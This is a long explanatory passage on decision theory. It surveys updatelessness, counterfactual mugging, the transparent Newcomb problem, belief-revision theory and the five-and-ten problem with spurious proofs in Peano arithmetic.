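CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer. An agent who follows action-based FDT intervenes on what her function returns for her own number. The post's author isn't sure what happens then, but believes no one volunteers, because agents with different numbers treat their decisions as independent.

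Under policy-based FDT, the agent chooses a plan for all 1,000 numbers at once. The best plans have exactly one volunteer, and each is worth just under $999,000 to an agent who doesn't yet know her number.

There are 1,000 of these plans, one for each possible volunteer, all equally good, and FDT as published has no rule for choosing among them. The agents in the example still succeed as long as the tie-break does not depend on their own numbers, because they share a deterministic procedure and so break the tie the same way.

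Agents who break ties differently can do much worse. Suppose each agent is equally likely to favour the plan in which number 1 volunteers or the plan in which number 1,000 does, and assumes that everyone else has the same preference. With probability 1/4, numbers 1 and 1,000 each expect the other to volunteer. Then no one volunteers and everyone gets nothing, even though they all followed FDT.

A defender of FDT can fairly reply that these agents have false beliefs about each other, which puts the case outside the claimed scope. But correct beliefs alone would not solve the problem. An agent who knows that the others break ties differently is no longer choosing for all thousand agents, and has to work out what different functions will return. To claim optimality in games like this one, FDT must either include a tie-breaking rule or assume that everyone already shares one.

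A commenter on the post asks whether a good theory needs to pick one option in such cases instead of tossing a coin. If the agents can randomise, each should volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%. On average about seven agents volunteer, and the chance that no one does is about 0.1%. The expected payoff is about $992,000, less than 1% below that of the best plan, and the agents don't have to agree on who volunteers.

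Even with a shared rule, the chosen volunteer can object that once she knows her number, she knows she will lose $1 and gain nothing. If she alone refused, she would save the dollar and the other 999 agents would lose $1 million each. As loops notes, someone who already knows that the tie-break goes against her would not want to start following FDT. She volunteers only because the plan looked good before she learned her number.

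### Forgetting a coin toss

Counterfactual mugging isolates this feature. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) uses a version in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $1,000 only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

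Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. With these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent who pays loses $100 and gets nothing in return.

| What she keeps | If she pays | If she refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules and the result of the toss | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
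| The rules alone | $450 on average | $0 | Pay |

This case is awkward for Leong's method. Unlike seeing the million in the transparent box, seeing heads implies nothing about what she will do. Both options are consistent with everything she knows, so she doesn't need to erase anything, and if she erases nothing, she should refuse. To reach UDT's answer, she must erase the result of the toss for some reason other than consistency.

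The usual reason is stability. As with the transparent boxes, CDT and EDT agents would commit in advance if they could, but without a commitment they choose differently when the time comes. Soto describes this as different versions of the agent working against each other. An updateless agent needs no commitment, because she still gives weight to the world in which the coin landed tails.

A commenter objects that refusing need not involve any inconsistency. In sophisticated choice, a standard philosophical account, an agent predicts what she will do later and plans around it. She expects to refuse, so she never makes a plan that she fails to carry out. Dai replies that before hearing the result, such an agent would still turn herself into one who pays if she could. Schwarz and MacAskill disagree with FDT's defenders, over blackmail and the bomb, about whether preferring a different disposition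 beforehand makes a choice like refusing a mistake.

### Forgetting a mathematical fact

In another version of the problem, the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays her $1,000 if she would have paid had it been even. To rule out a trick, Soto suggests that the agent could choose the position of the digit herself before she knows what the game is.

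An agent who has no idea what the digit is gives each case a probability of one half, so paying is again worth $450. Then she calculates the digit and finds that it is even. If she still pays, she is logically updateless, meaning she chooses as if she had not learned the result.

A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, so an agent who forgets the toss compares two possible worlds. But if the trillionth digit is even, no consistent world has an odd one. An agent who forgets calculating the digit is still comparing a possible world with an impossible one, though she can no longer tell which is which. Logical updatelessness therefore brings back the impossible suppositions that Leong wanted erasure to replace.

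The predictor has a similar difficulty. To find out what the agent would do after a different coin toss, it can run her program with a different input. But if it falsely tells her program that the digit is even, the program may calculate the digit and find that it is odd. The predictor would have to alter the calculation as well, and it is unclear which parts of her thinking to change. In the discussion under Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), a commenter says it is unclear whether the agent should be able to discover the digit's true parity in such a case.

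Much of the technical work on this problem uses logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them the longer they run. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a version of the mugging for them. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows a bit, 0 or 1, that the predictor does not know. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. An agent that has worked out that the bit is 0 takes the $10 because it is more than $5, so it would have missed the reward if the bit had been 1.

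Attempts to build agents that avoid this have run into different problems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that its construction confuses uncertainty about which logical theory is true with uncertainty about the results of computations. Any sound theory with enough arithmetic gives the same trillionth digit of pi, so uncertainty about which theory is true does not make the digit uncertain. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a substitute for updatelessness, but it requires a logical counterfactual to start with and so does not help find one.

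*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers a simpler remedy. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy for how to use the results of a longer run. If the short run ends before the inductor has worked out the digit, the agent can choose to pay and still learn the digit afterwards. The post shows that this handles several problems that seemed to need full logical updatelessness, but concedes that the approach promises little of the insight one would want from a real solution. Someone also has to choose a length for the first run that is long enough to keep the agent from choosing its policy in near-total ignorance, but short enough that it doesn't already know the digit.

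### Choosing a starting point

Soto worked on this problem with Abram Demski. They used logical inductors to represent an agent that keeps learning mathematics, and hoped to combine the benefits of learning with those of updatelessness. According to Soto, the work instead strengthened the case that the two conflict, and left exactly what the agent should update on as a "free parameter".

Suppose a quiz host might one day offer a prize for knowing whether the trillionth digit is even. The agent now has a reason to learn the digit and use it to answer the host, but she still has a reason not to let it affect how she treats the mugger. If she knew she would meet only these two people, she could commit to a separate response for each. But she can't foresee every situation in which a fact might help or harm her.

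She also cannot learn everything first and then decide which facts to ignore. If her choice of what to ignore depends on what she has learned, she has already lost the benefit of ignoring it. Otherwise, she is just following her earlier beliefs.

The choice of starting point affects what she does. Let r be the probability that she gives to an even digit at the starting point. Then:

Value of a policy of paying = (1 − r) × $1,000 − r × $100 = $1,000 − $1,100 × r

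This is positive when r is below about 91%. If she starts from complete ignorance, r is 50% and she pays. If she starts after a quick calculation has made her 95% sure that the digit is even, she refuses. Each starting point accurately describes what she believed at some time.

It is hard to know how far back to go if an agent must choose its policy from the earliest starting point. Everyone who knows that pi begins with 3 once did not know it, so a mugger could demand $100 because the first digit is odd and promise that she would have paid $1,000 had it been even. Few people would feel bound by the opinions about pi that they held as small children. But if it is reasonable to forget the trillionth digit and unreasonable to forget the first, some principle has to separate the two cases.

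Early starting points are also dangerous because the agent knows little when she chooses her policy. Soto illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down and both suffer badly if neither does. A player who waits to see what the other does can avoid the worst result, but an opponent who knows this can win by committing to stand firm. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, even before thinking about what the other is likely to do. If both commit while still believing the other will probably back down, neither backs down and both suffer badly.

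Yudkowsky replied in the comments that updateless agents never need to fear information. For them, learning means responding to new facts in the way their past selves would have wanted. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn and plan to use what it learns. But the agent's starting beliefs must still determine which facts will affect which actions, and agents who start with different beliefs may choose policies that clash. Soto has found no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would converge on compatible beliefs. Like the agents who break ties differently in the volunteer's dilemma, they could all follow the same theory and still fail to coordinate.

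One commenter suggests updating on the results of computations but not on observations. The agent would then pay when the coin lands heads and refuse when the digit of pi turns out to be even. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and the commenter accepts losing in the rare cases that resemble the mugging with pi. This policy also suits Leong's approach better than full logical updatelessness does, because the alternatives the agent compares contain no false arithmetic.

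Soto has two objections. The first, argued by philosophers such as W. V. Quine, is that there is no sharp boundary between facts known by reasoning and facts known by experience. The second is that an agent who updates on every calculation may lose out to others who do not. The commenter answers the first by defining the boundary for a particular agent, with a fixed set of possible universes and a fixed channel for observations. This seems good enough in practice, since a programmer can usually distinguish a program's inputs from its internal calculations. The second objection is harder to answer, because its strength depends on how often the other agents could profit.

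Demski and others have been developing a less rigid approach. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes it as letting an agent change her probabilities in some ways without fully updating on the evidence. For example, an agent who realises she had overlooked a whole class of possibilities might revise her starting beliefs to include them, then choose the policy that looks best from the revised beliefs. Soto sees this as a way to find partial commitments that look sensible given what people know now, rather than a way to resolve the conflict between learning and updatelessness. Soto also reports that researchers still disagree about whether it could achieve more.

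## Deciding which assumption to give up

Leong's doubts about erasure came from the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent has to forget the million dollars in front of her. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, posted in November 2019, Leong asked which assumption to erase or relax instead of which information to erase.

Leong relaxes the assumption "I see a full box" by replacing it with the weaker "I, or a simulation of me, see a full box". An agent who would take both boxes can satisfy the weaker assumption, because the predictor simulates her in front of a full box, the simulation takes both, and the real agent finds the large box empty. An agent who sees the million and takes only the large box also satisfies it. The second agent is richer, so Leong endorses one-boxing.

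Leong admits that this is nearly the same as erasing the assumption. The agent already knew that the predictor had simulated her, so the weaker statement adds nothing to what she knows. But it makes the result easier to defend, because deleting a sentence seems to change the problem, while someone who only reads it loosely can claim to be answering the original question. The new wording assumes that the predictor runs simulations. If the predictor only reasons about the agent's source code, nobody in a two-boxer's world sees a full box, and the statement has to be weakened further.

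### Three assumptions that conflict

Leong's argument uses three assumptions:

- **Sight:** the agent sees a full box.
- **Rule:** the box is full only if the predictor expected her to take it alone on seeing it full.
- **Perfection:** the predictor is never wrong.

Any two of these are compatible with taking both boxes, but all three together are not. To consider taking both, she has to give up at least one, and the choice affects the answer:

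| Given up | If she takes one box | If she takes both | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box |
| Rule | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes |
| Perfection | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes |

The first row assumes that the predictor fills the box for one-boxers, and that an agent who finds it empty takes both boxes. In the second row, the million is in the box for some other reason, perhaps because the predictor fills every box. The predictor's forecast is still correct but doesn't affect the money.

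The third row needs more explanation, because people usually say that one-boxing is better against an imperfect predictor too. Let ε be the predictor's error rate. Before anyone looks in the box, the two policies are worth:

One box on seeing it full: (1 − ε) × $1,000,000 + ε × $1,000 = $1,000,000 − $999,000 × ε

Both boxes on seeing it full: ε × $1,001,000 + (1 − ε) × $1,000 = $1,000 + $1,000,000 × ε

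One-boxing is the better policy as long as ε is below about 49.97%, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. Yet whatever the error rate, a two-boxer who sees a full box gets $1,000 more than a one-boxer who sees one. With an error rate of 1%, 9,900 out of 10,000 one-boxers see the million, compared with 100 out of 10,000 two-boxers. The policy comparison counts all 20,000 people, including those who see an empty box, so it drops the assumption that the agent sees a full box as well as the assumption that the predictor is perfect.

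If the predictor is imperfect, the contradiction that made her give up an assumption also disappears, because taking both boxes is consistent with everything she knows. If she still sets aside what she sees, she needs another reason, as she does after the coin toss in counterfactual mugging.

CDT and FDT differ in which assumption they give up. When a CDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she leaves the money where it is, so she imagines a world where the predictor has made a mistake. *When to take one box, when to take two* observes that under FDT, imagining a different output from the decision function means imagining different box contents. Topper describes CDT as making minimal changes to the agent's picture of the world, EDT as making large ones, and FDT as somewhere in between. But it isn't obvious how to measure the size of a change, since each row of the table gives up exactly one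 assumption.

### Inputs that describe impossible situations

If she keeps the rule and perfection, the predictor has to forecast a two-boxer's response to a full box that she will never see. With Leong's device of an input that describes such a box, the game runs as follows:

1. The predictor runs the agent's program on the input "full" and records the output.
2. It puts the million in the large box if the output is "one box", and otherwise leaves the box empty.
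3. The real agent looks at the box, and her program runs on whichever input is true.

A program that answers "both boxes" to "full" receives that input only in the first step, when the input is false. A two-boxer never faces a full box, so there is no contradiction.

Forecasting the agent's response to a fixed input avoids a contradiction. A commenter on Leong's post points out that a perfect predictor often can't exist if it reveals something about its prediction, because the agent can do the opposite. For example, suppose an agent takes both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty. A predictor that had to forecast her actual choice, and filled the large box only if it expected one-boxing, would be wrong either way. Under the rule above, the predictor forecasts only her response to a full box, so it correctly expects her to take both and leaves the large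 box empty.

Leong also objects to the idea that the agent herself might be the simulation, because an accurate simulation only has to make the same choices in decision problems and could even be an irrational agent with the opposite preferences. A commenter replies that one could replace a person's neurons with machines one at a time, so there is no sharp line between her and a simulation, and decision theory can't have separate rules for the two. Leong compares the simulation to a forged Michael Jackson autograph, which is still a forgery even if it matches a real one atom for atom. Leong later allows that some simulations might be you in some sense.

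The payoffs are the same whether or not the simulation is the agent, because only the program's output affects the money. But Leong's revision is needed only if the simulation is not the agent. If it were, "I see a full box" would already be true of some two-boxers, so there would be no need to relax that assumption.

### What the theory of belief change adds

Logicians have studied a similar problem since the 1980s: when someone has to stop believing a conclusion, which of the beliefs that imply it should she give up? Their work closely fits the three assumptions, but nobody seems to have applied it to FDT.

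The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the standard theory, the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Removing a belief p is called contraction. It starts with the "remainders", the largest subsets of a person's beliefs that don't imply p. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the person keeps the beliefs that all the chosen remainders share.

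Suppose the agent's beliefs are the three assumptions and their consequence, "she takes one box", which she wants to remove. (The AGM model itself uses sets that contain all their logical consequences, but related models use plain lists like this one.) The remainders are the three possible pairs of assumptions:

- If she selects only the pair without the sight, she gets the first row of the table.
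- If she selects all three pairs, they have nothing in common and she loses every assumption.
- If she selects the pair without the sight and the pair without perfection, only the rule survives. Adding an error rate then gives the policy comparison.

The basic AGM postulates allow any of these selections. Gärdenfors proposed narrowing them down by ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", meaning how useful they are in inquiry or deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature generally rank above single facts because they explain more. The full box is a single fact, while the rule and the predictor's perfection are more like laws, so on this ranking she gives up her belief that the box is full and takes one box. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she would likewise keep "we will do the same thing", give up "my twin will cooperate", and cooperate.

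FDT's defenders want these answers, but the same ranking can lead to terrible decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses Frank Jackson's example of a thrill-seeking but not suicidal friend who sits on the edge of a roof with no net below. Suppose she knows that there is no net and that she never jumps without one. It follows that she won't jump. To consider jumping, she has to give up either the generalisation about herself or the single fact that there is no net. If generalisations outrank facts, she imagines a world with a net, concludes that jumping would be fun, and jumps. FDT doesn't recommend this, because nobody decided whether to put up a net by predicting her choice. So a ranking suited to FDT would have to consider what depends on her decision, as well as which beliefs resemble laws. A critic of FDT such as MacAskill could make a similar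 complaint about the bomb, since with a perfect predictor, following the ranking means giving up the belief that there is a bomb in front of you.

The AGM model does solve one difficulty with Leong's original table, where "takes one box" also covered an agent who finds the large box empty, takes it alone and gets nothing. The model's Recovery postulate requires that an agent who removes a belief and then adds it back regains every belief she lost. Suppose that removing "she takes one box" also makes her lose the belief that the large box is full. Adding the first belief back can restore the second only if she kept the conditional "if she takes one box, the large box is full" throughout, and this conditional rules out the case where she takes only the empty box.

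However, Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. Suppose you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then find out that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells you that she had a child. By Recovery, you should believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although your only evidence for either was the novel. The conditional about the boxes survives because the agent once believed both halves of it, which is an equally poor reason.

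Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, characterises contraction using counterfactuals. An agent who removes p keeps a belief exactly when she already held it and also believed that it would be true if p were false. After removing "she takes one box", she therefore keeps the belief that the box is full only if she thought the box would still be full if she did not take one box. CDT and FDT disagree about whether it would be, so we can't use contraction alone to decide between them.

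### Premises that context supplies

A theory of counterfactuals called premise semantics has the same gap. On this view, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C follows from A and certain other premises. In Angelika Kratzer's version, context divides these premises into facts we must keep and facts we keep where possible. There may be several ways to keep as many of the second kind as possible, and the counterfactual is true only if C follows in all of them.

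If all three assumptions are negotiable, there are three ways to keep two of them while supposing that she takes both boxes. She gets $1,000 in one and $1,001,000 in the other two, so neither "she would get $1,000" nor "she would get $1,001,000" is true. If the rule and perfection are fixed, she would get $1,000. If what she sees is fixed, she would get $1,001,000. The theory gives a definite answer once someone has decided which assumptions are fixed, but the dispute is about that decision.

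In one example, a light is on exactly when its two switches, A and B, are both up. A is up and B is down, so the light is off. Most people agree that if B had been up, the light would have been on. But the original 2019 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* explains that Frank Veltman's form of premise semantics doesn't give this result. "A is up" and "the light is off" together imply that B is down, so to suppose that B is up, one has to give up one of them. The theory allows either choice, and if one gives up "A is up", the light may stay off.

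Katrin Schulz argues that we should give up only facts that depend on the one we are changing. When we change switch B, we therefore give up the state of the light, which depends causally on B, and keep the position of switch A, which does not. This rule also gives the right answer on the roof, where the missing net doesn't depend on whether the friend jumps. For the transparent boxes, however, causal dependence leads to CDT's answer, since her choice does not cause the money to be there. To reach FDT's answer, we would have to replace causal dependence with subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what depends subjunctively on what.

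The closest published work may be Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, which focuses on FDT's need for a theory of counterpossibles.

### Convention, wording or code

In 2019, Leong himself thought that people relax the assumption about what the agent sees because they share an understanding of what counts as the same problem. *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, posted on 30 November, looks for that understanding in the problem's wording.

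For example, "Omega is a perfect predictor" (Omega is the usual name for the predictor) suggests that Omega would be right whatever you chose. If a reliable source only tells you that Omega will predict your choice correctly, this might be true of your actual choice alone. The word "always", as in "the box always contains $1,000", suggests that a fact holds in every alternative, and so does presenting the fact as a rule of the game. "The box contains $1 million" is ambiguous. But if you are told that the box contains either nothing or $1 million, and that in this case it contains $1 million, the first part seems to describe all the alternatives and the second only the actual world.

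Leong uses this to criticize erasure. Either the wording already specifies what holds in every alternative, so we don't need to choose something to erase, or the wording is ambiguous and we need to clarify the problem. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* returns to the two-player game in which a player's information determines whether the other's choice looks fixed or linked to their own. If you are told both that the other player will choose A and that you will both choose the same, A is your only possible choice.

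Ordinary language supports Leong up to a point. W. V. Quine noted that we might say Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in charge during the Korean War, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we are discussing his brutality or his choice of weapons. Most theorists accept that context helps determine which facts we keep.

The wording of a puzzle can settle what its author meant, but a person facing two real boxes has only her evidence about the predictor and the money. If two accurate descriptions of her situation recommend different actions, she needs a reason to prefer one description. Leong acknowledges this difficulty, writing that what makes a decision good surely isn't just a matter of convention, and suggests that the answer may resemble Abram Demski's view that probabilities are somewhere between subjective and objective.

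One commenter rejects the distinctions altogether, saying that there is only one world, that alternatives exist only in our heads, and that Leong's paired phrases mean the same thing. Leong largely shares the intuition that there is only one world, but thinks we can still construct meaningful alternatives in our models of it, in more than one way.

Another commenter, under the earlier post, wrote a short Haskell program in which two-boxing was a consistent outcome of the transparent Newcomb problem, and asked Leong which part was wrong. Leong replied that a valid proof can have a false premise, so the commenter also had to justify the claim that the program represented the problem correctly. If the problem is taken literally, you see a full box, and then you must one-box. The program instead represented a problem in which you or a simulation of you sees a full box. Leong agreed with that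 reading but didn't want to adopt it without an argument. The commenter then accepted that the two of them didn't disagree, because Leong was only justifying what people already do.

Writing a program is useful because it forces the programmer to choose which assumption to give up, but it can't justify the choice. An equally consistent program could fill the large box for everyone and then run the agent once. In that program, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking only the large one.

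### Explaining counterfactuals without using them

The philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed a version of this problem in 1947, using the example "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." To reach that conclusion, we keep the facts that the match is dry and that the room has oxygen, but not the fact that the match is unlit. Logical consistency isn't enough to decide which facts to keep, because a match can be struck and stay unlit. Choosing the facts that would still hold if I had struck the match explains one counterfactual with others.

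Leong raised a broader version of the worry in *The Nature of Counterfactuals*. Presumably the reason not to believe that the world would explode if you published a blog post is that people who reason like that would do worse than people who don't. But to judge this, we have to compare how they fare in various possible worlds, so we need to know which worlds to count as possible. Someone might count only our world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We could object that reasoning from those two worlds leads to bad decisions, but we would again be relying on our own idea of what is possible. An agent will tend to conclude that agents who use her set of possible worlds decide best, whichever set she starts with.

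This affects both the claim that FDT is optimal and the choice of what to erase. Leong cites Caspar Oesterheld's argument that there may be no neutral measure of performance for comparing decision theories. The disagreement over whether to compare everyone or only the people who see a full box fits that argument.

Leong thinks the circularity is tolerable because the alternative is to reach a point where we have no justification at all, and because we can revise our starting assumptions when evidence counts against them, as physicists revised their ideas about space and time after Einstein. But Leong admits having almost no idea how to handle circular reasoning in general, or how to get from this account to a concrete theory of counterfactuals.

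Leong later offered $1,000 for the best post on the subject. The winner, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* by the forum user TailCalled, argues that people invented counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and which ones survive depends on what those differences cause. In a causal universe, this selection favours agents who reason causally. It doesn't require anyone to imagine an alternative, because the different organisms all exist.

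This explains well why our ordinary counterfactuals are not arbitrary, but it helps less with predictors. Selection favours different agents in different environments. In Topper's simulations, where agents repeatedly faced an accurate predictor, FDT agents displaced CDT agents. Our ancestors rarely, if ever, met anyone who could forecast their choices that well, so evolution had little chance to shape human intuitions about which assumption to give up when facing the transparent boxes.

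## Computing the alternatives by proof search or intervention

Leong's methods remove either a fact the agent knows or part of an assumption. Other researchers have tried to let the agent keep everything it knows, including its own source code, and calculate what each option would lead to. Their standard test is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but a program that reasons carefully about itself may take the $5.

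### How a proof can cost $5

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that makes this mistake. The world pays the agent whatever it takes. The agent knows the world's code and its own, and follows these steps:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs, say in Peano arithmetic (PA), of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
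2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

This looks sensible, because the agent takes the $5 only after proving that the $5 is worth more. One would expect the search to fail. But let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", and suppose that PA proves S. Then:

- The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
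- It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
- It doesn't take the $10. In classical logic, an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part is true, so the second half of S is true as well.

So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can prove this implication, since the argument concerns only two short programs. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, PA therefore proves S. An agent that searches for long enough finds such a proof and takes the $5.

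Because the agent never takes the $10, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million". PA has therefore not proved anything false. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't correct the error, because the agent's own choice makes the statement true.

People also make strange predictions about things they would never do. Someone who is sure to take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm because the prediction is about the worse option and she still takes the $10, whereas the program's strange prediction is about the better option.

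*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* reduces the mistake to a simpler case. An agent can drink coffee or kill itself, and much prefers the coffee. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. Löb's theorem implies that it kills itself, although a proof that it will is no reason to do it.

### Search order, doubt and random trials

The first program treats the two bills differently, since finding a proof can only make it take the $5. A program that treats them alike would take whichever bill is better according to the first proof it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if the world pays the same amounts and is harder to analyse, that proof gets longer, while the spurious proof bypasses the complicated part and hardly grows, so in a complicated enough world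 the agent finds the spurious proof first.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can still make the usual mistake in the five-and-ten problem even if it might never be certain what it will do, because its hardware could fail. If it is 95% sure that it faces the problem, it can make the mistake within that 95%. Doubt can also produce foolish expectations. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects that if it went right it would be insane and things would go badly, so it keeps going left. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example, in which an agent supposing that it takes the better action would also suppose that it should pay to have itself reset. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* concludes that the value of an option should not include what we infer from the fact that we chose it.

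Another remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent occasionally try every action, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. Over many rounds, this teaches the agent that the $10 bill is worth $10, but it can mislead an agent whom others predict. For example, suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't hold a single anomaly against the agent. A habit of stealing would lose it the job. Random trials therefore don't teach the agent what happens when it acts predictably, which it needs to know in Newcomb's problem.

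### Playing chicken

The standard fix is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. According to a comment on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $10 if it proves that it takes the $5.

If the agent finds a proof in PA that it will not take some action, it takes that action. PA would then also prove that the agent takes the action, because PA can prove the output of any program that halts, and PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof before it acts, and this rule is never triggered.

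The rule also blocks the argument for S. PA proves from the world's code that taking the $10 pays $10. If PA also proved S, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would find this proof and, following the rule, take the $10. So a proof of S would no longer make the agent take the $5, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails. The agent only has to search a little longer for proofs about its own action than for proofs about payoffs, so that it doesn't miss the proof that it won't take the $10.

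A commenter under *A simple approach to 5-and-10* recalls that researchers later found they could do without the playing-chicken rule. Modal UDT, for example, searches for proofs about the best outcome first, which has much the same effect. If PA proved that the agent avoids an action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would take it unless it had already found a proof that another action leads to that outcome.

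A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* prefers a related method. For each action, the agent finds the highest minimum payoff it can prove, then takes the action with the highest proven minimum. A spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing can't hurt, because the agent can still prove that taking it yields at least $10.

The same commenter discusses a proposal to keep the agent's source code out of its axioms. PA then can't prove that finding a proof of S would make the agent take the $5. They object that this restores a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. An agent that can't inspect its own code would also struggle to recognise a disguised copy of itself, which FDT needs it to do.

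These safeguards protect only an agent that is reasoning about its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", although "Medium" has a higher payoff and "High" has the highest. PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets the highest payoff. A best-outcome-first search may therefore select "Medium" as the program's best option. They wonder whether such a program counts as an agent, and compare it to a rock with "Low" written on it.

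When the search evaluates its own choice, they argue, PA can't prove that the agent avoids any option. That claim is slightly too strong. If the search first checks whether taking the $10 pays $10, the agent takes the $10 at once, and PA can prove that it doesn't take the $5. This is harmless because the agent has already chosen the better bill.

### Real and imitated forgetting

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong solves the five-and-ten problem by having the agent forget that it maximises utility. All it knows about itself is that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is

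5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

The agent's expected payoff is highest when p, its probability of taking the $5, is 0, so it should always take the $10. Every value of p describes a possible agent, so the comparison involves no contradiction and requires no random trials. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* relays a similar idea, that the agent should ask how a similar agent would fare.

Leong argues that playing chicken and other proof-based methods are tricks that let us act as though we had forgotten something without forgetting it. This seems right for the five-and-ten problem. An agent that plays chicken still has its source code, but it can't deduce its choice before making it, so it is about as ignorant of that choice as if it had erased the information.

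The comparison fits less well when other agents are involved. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, whoever erases information must decide whether to keep "my twin will cooperate" or "we will do the same thing". An agent that searches for proofs can read both programs and prove that they give the same output, so nobody has to make that decision for it. But it must then treat whatever it can prove as a consequence of its choice, and some of these consequences are not what we would expect to happen.

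### Short proofs and genuine consequences

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the length of proofs could identify an action's genuine consequences. If an agent doesn't take action 1, then "the agent takes action 1" implies every statement. But a proof that relies on this must first show that the agent doesn't take action 1, which may make it long. So if "action 1 leads to this outcome" has a much shorter proof than "action 1 does not lead to this outcome", perhaps that outcome is what would have happened if the agent had taken action 1.

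*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with two small programs:

- **World:** if the agent takes action 1, pay $10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it isn't. If the agent takes action 2, pay $5.
- **Agent:** take action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get $10". Otherwise, take action 2.

Since PA is consistent, we would expect action 1 to pay $10. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing. To see why, suppose that it takes action 1 and does get paid:

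1. The world pays for action 1 only if PA is consistent, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if I take action 1, I get $10".
3. PA can confirm that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. PA therefore proves that the agent gets $10, and so proves that PA is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

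PA does not prove the opposite, that action 1 yields something, because it cannot rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get nothing.

According to the conjecture, then, the agent would have got nothing if it had taken action 1. By the same reasoning, PA would have been inconsistent, but it is hard to believe that PA's consistency depends on what this program does. The search actually fails and the agent takes action 2, so it gets $5 when it could apparently have had $10.

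The example also works when both statements have proofs, and the shorter proof then supports the less plausible answer. If the agent searches only proofs up to some length n, the misleading proof that action 1 pays nothing is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 pays $10, by running the agent and finding that it doesn't take action 1. But any such proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

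The post attributes the problem to step 2, which reasons backwards from the action to the search that caused it. This inference is valid, but it doesn't tell us what would happen if the agent took action 1. Pearl's method avoids the problem by cutting an action's links to its causes, and the post concludes that logic has no good equivalent yet. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* similarly blames the five-and-ten problem on using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if".

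As with the two doors, adding the axiom that PA is consistent would improve the agent's choice. The agent could then prove that action 1 pays $10, and would take it. But the conjecture would still fail, because one could write a new world that checks the consistency of the stronger axioms.

### Cutting links between logical facts

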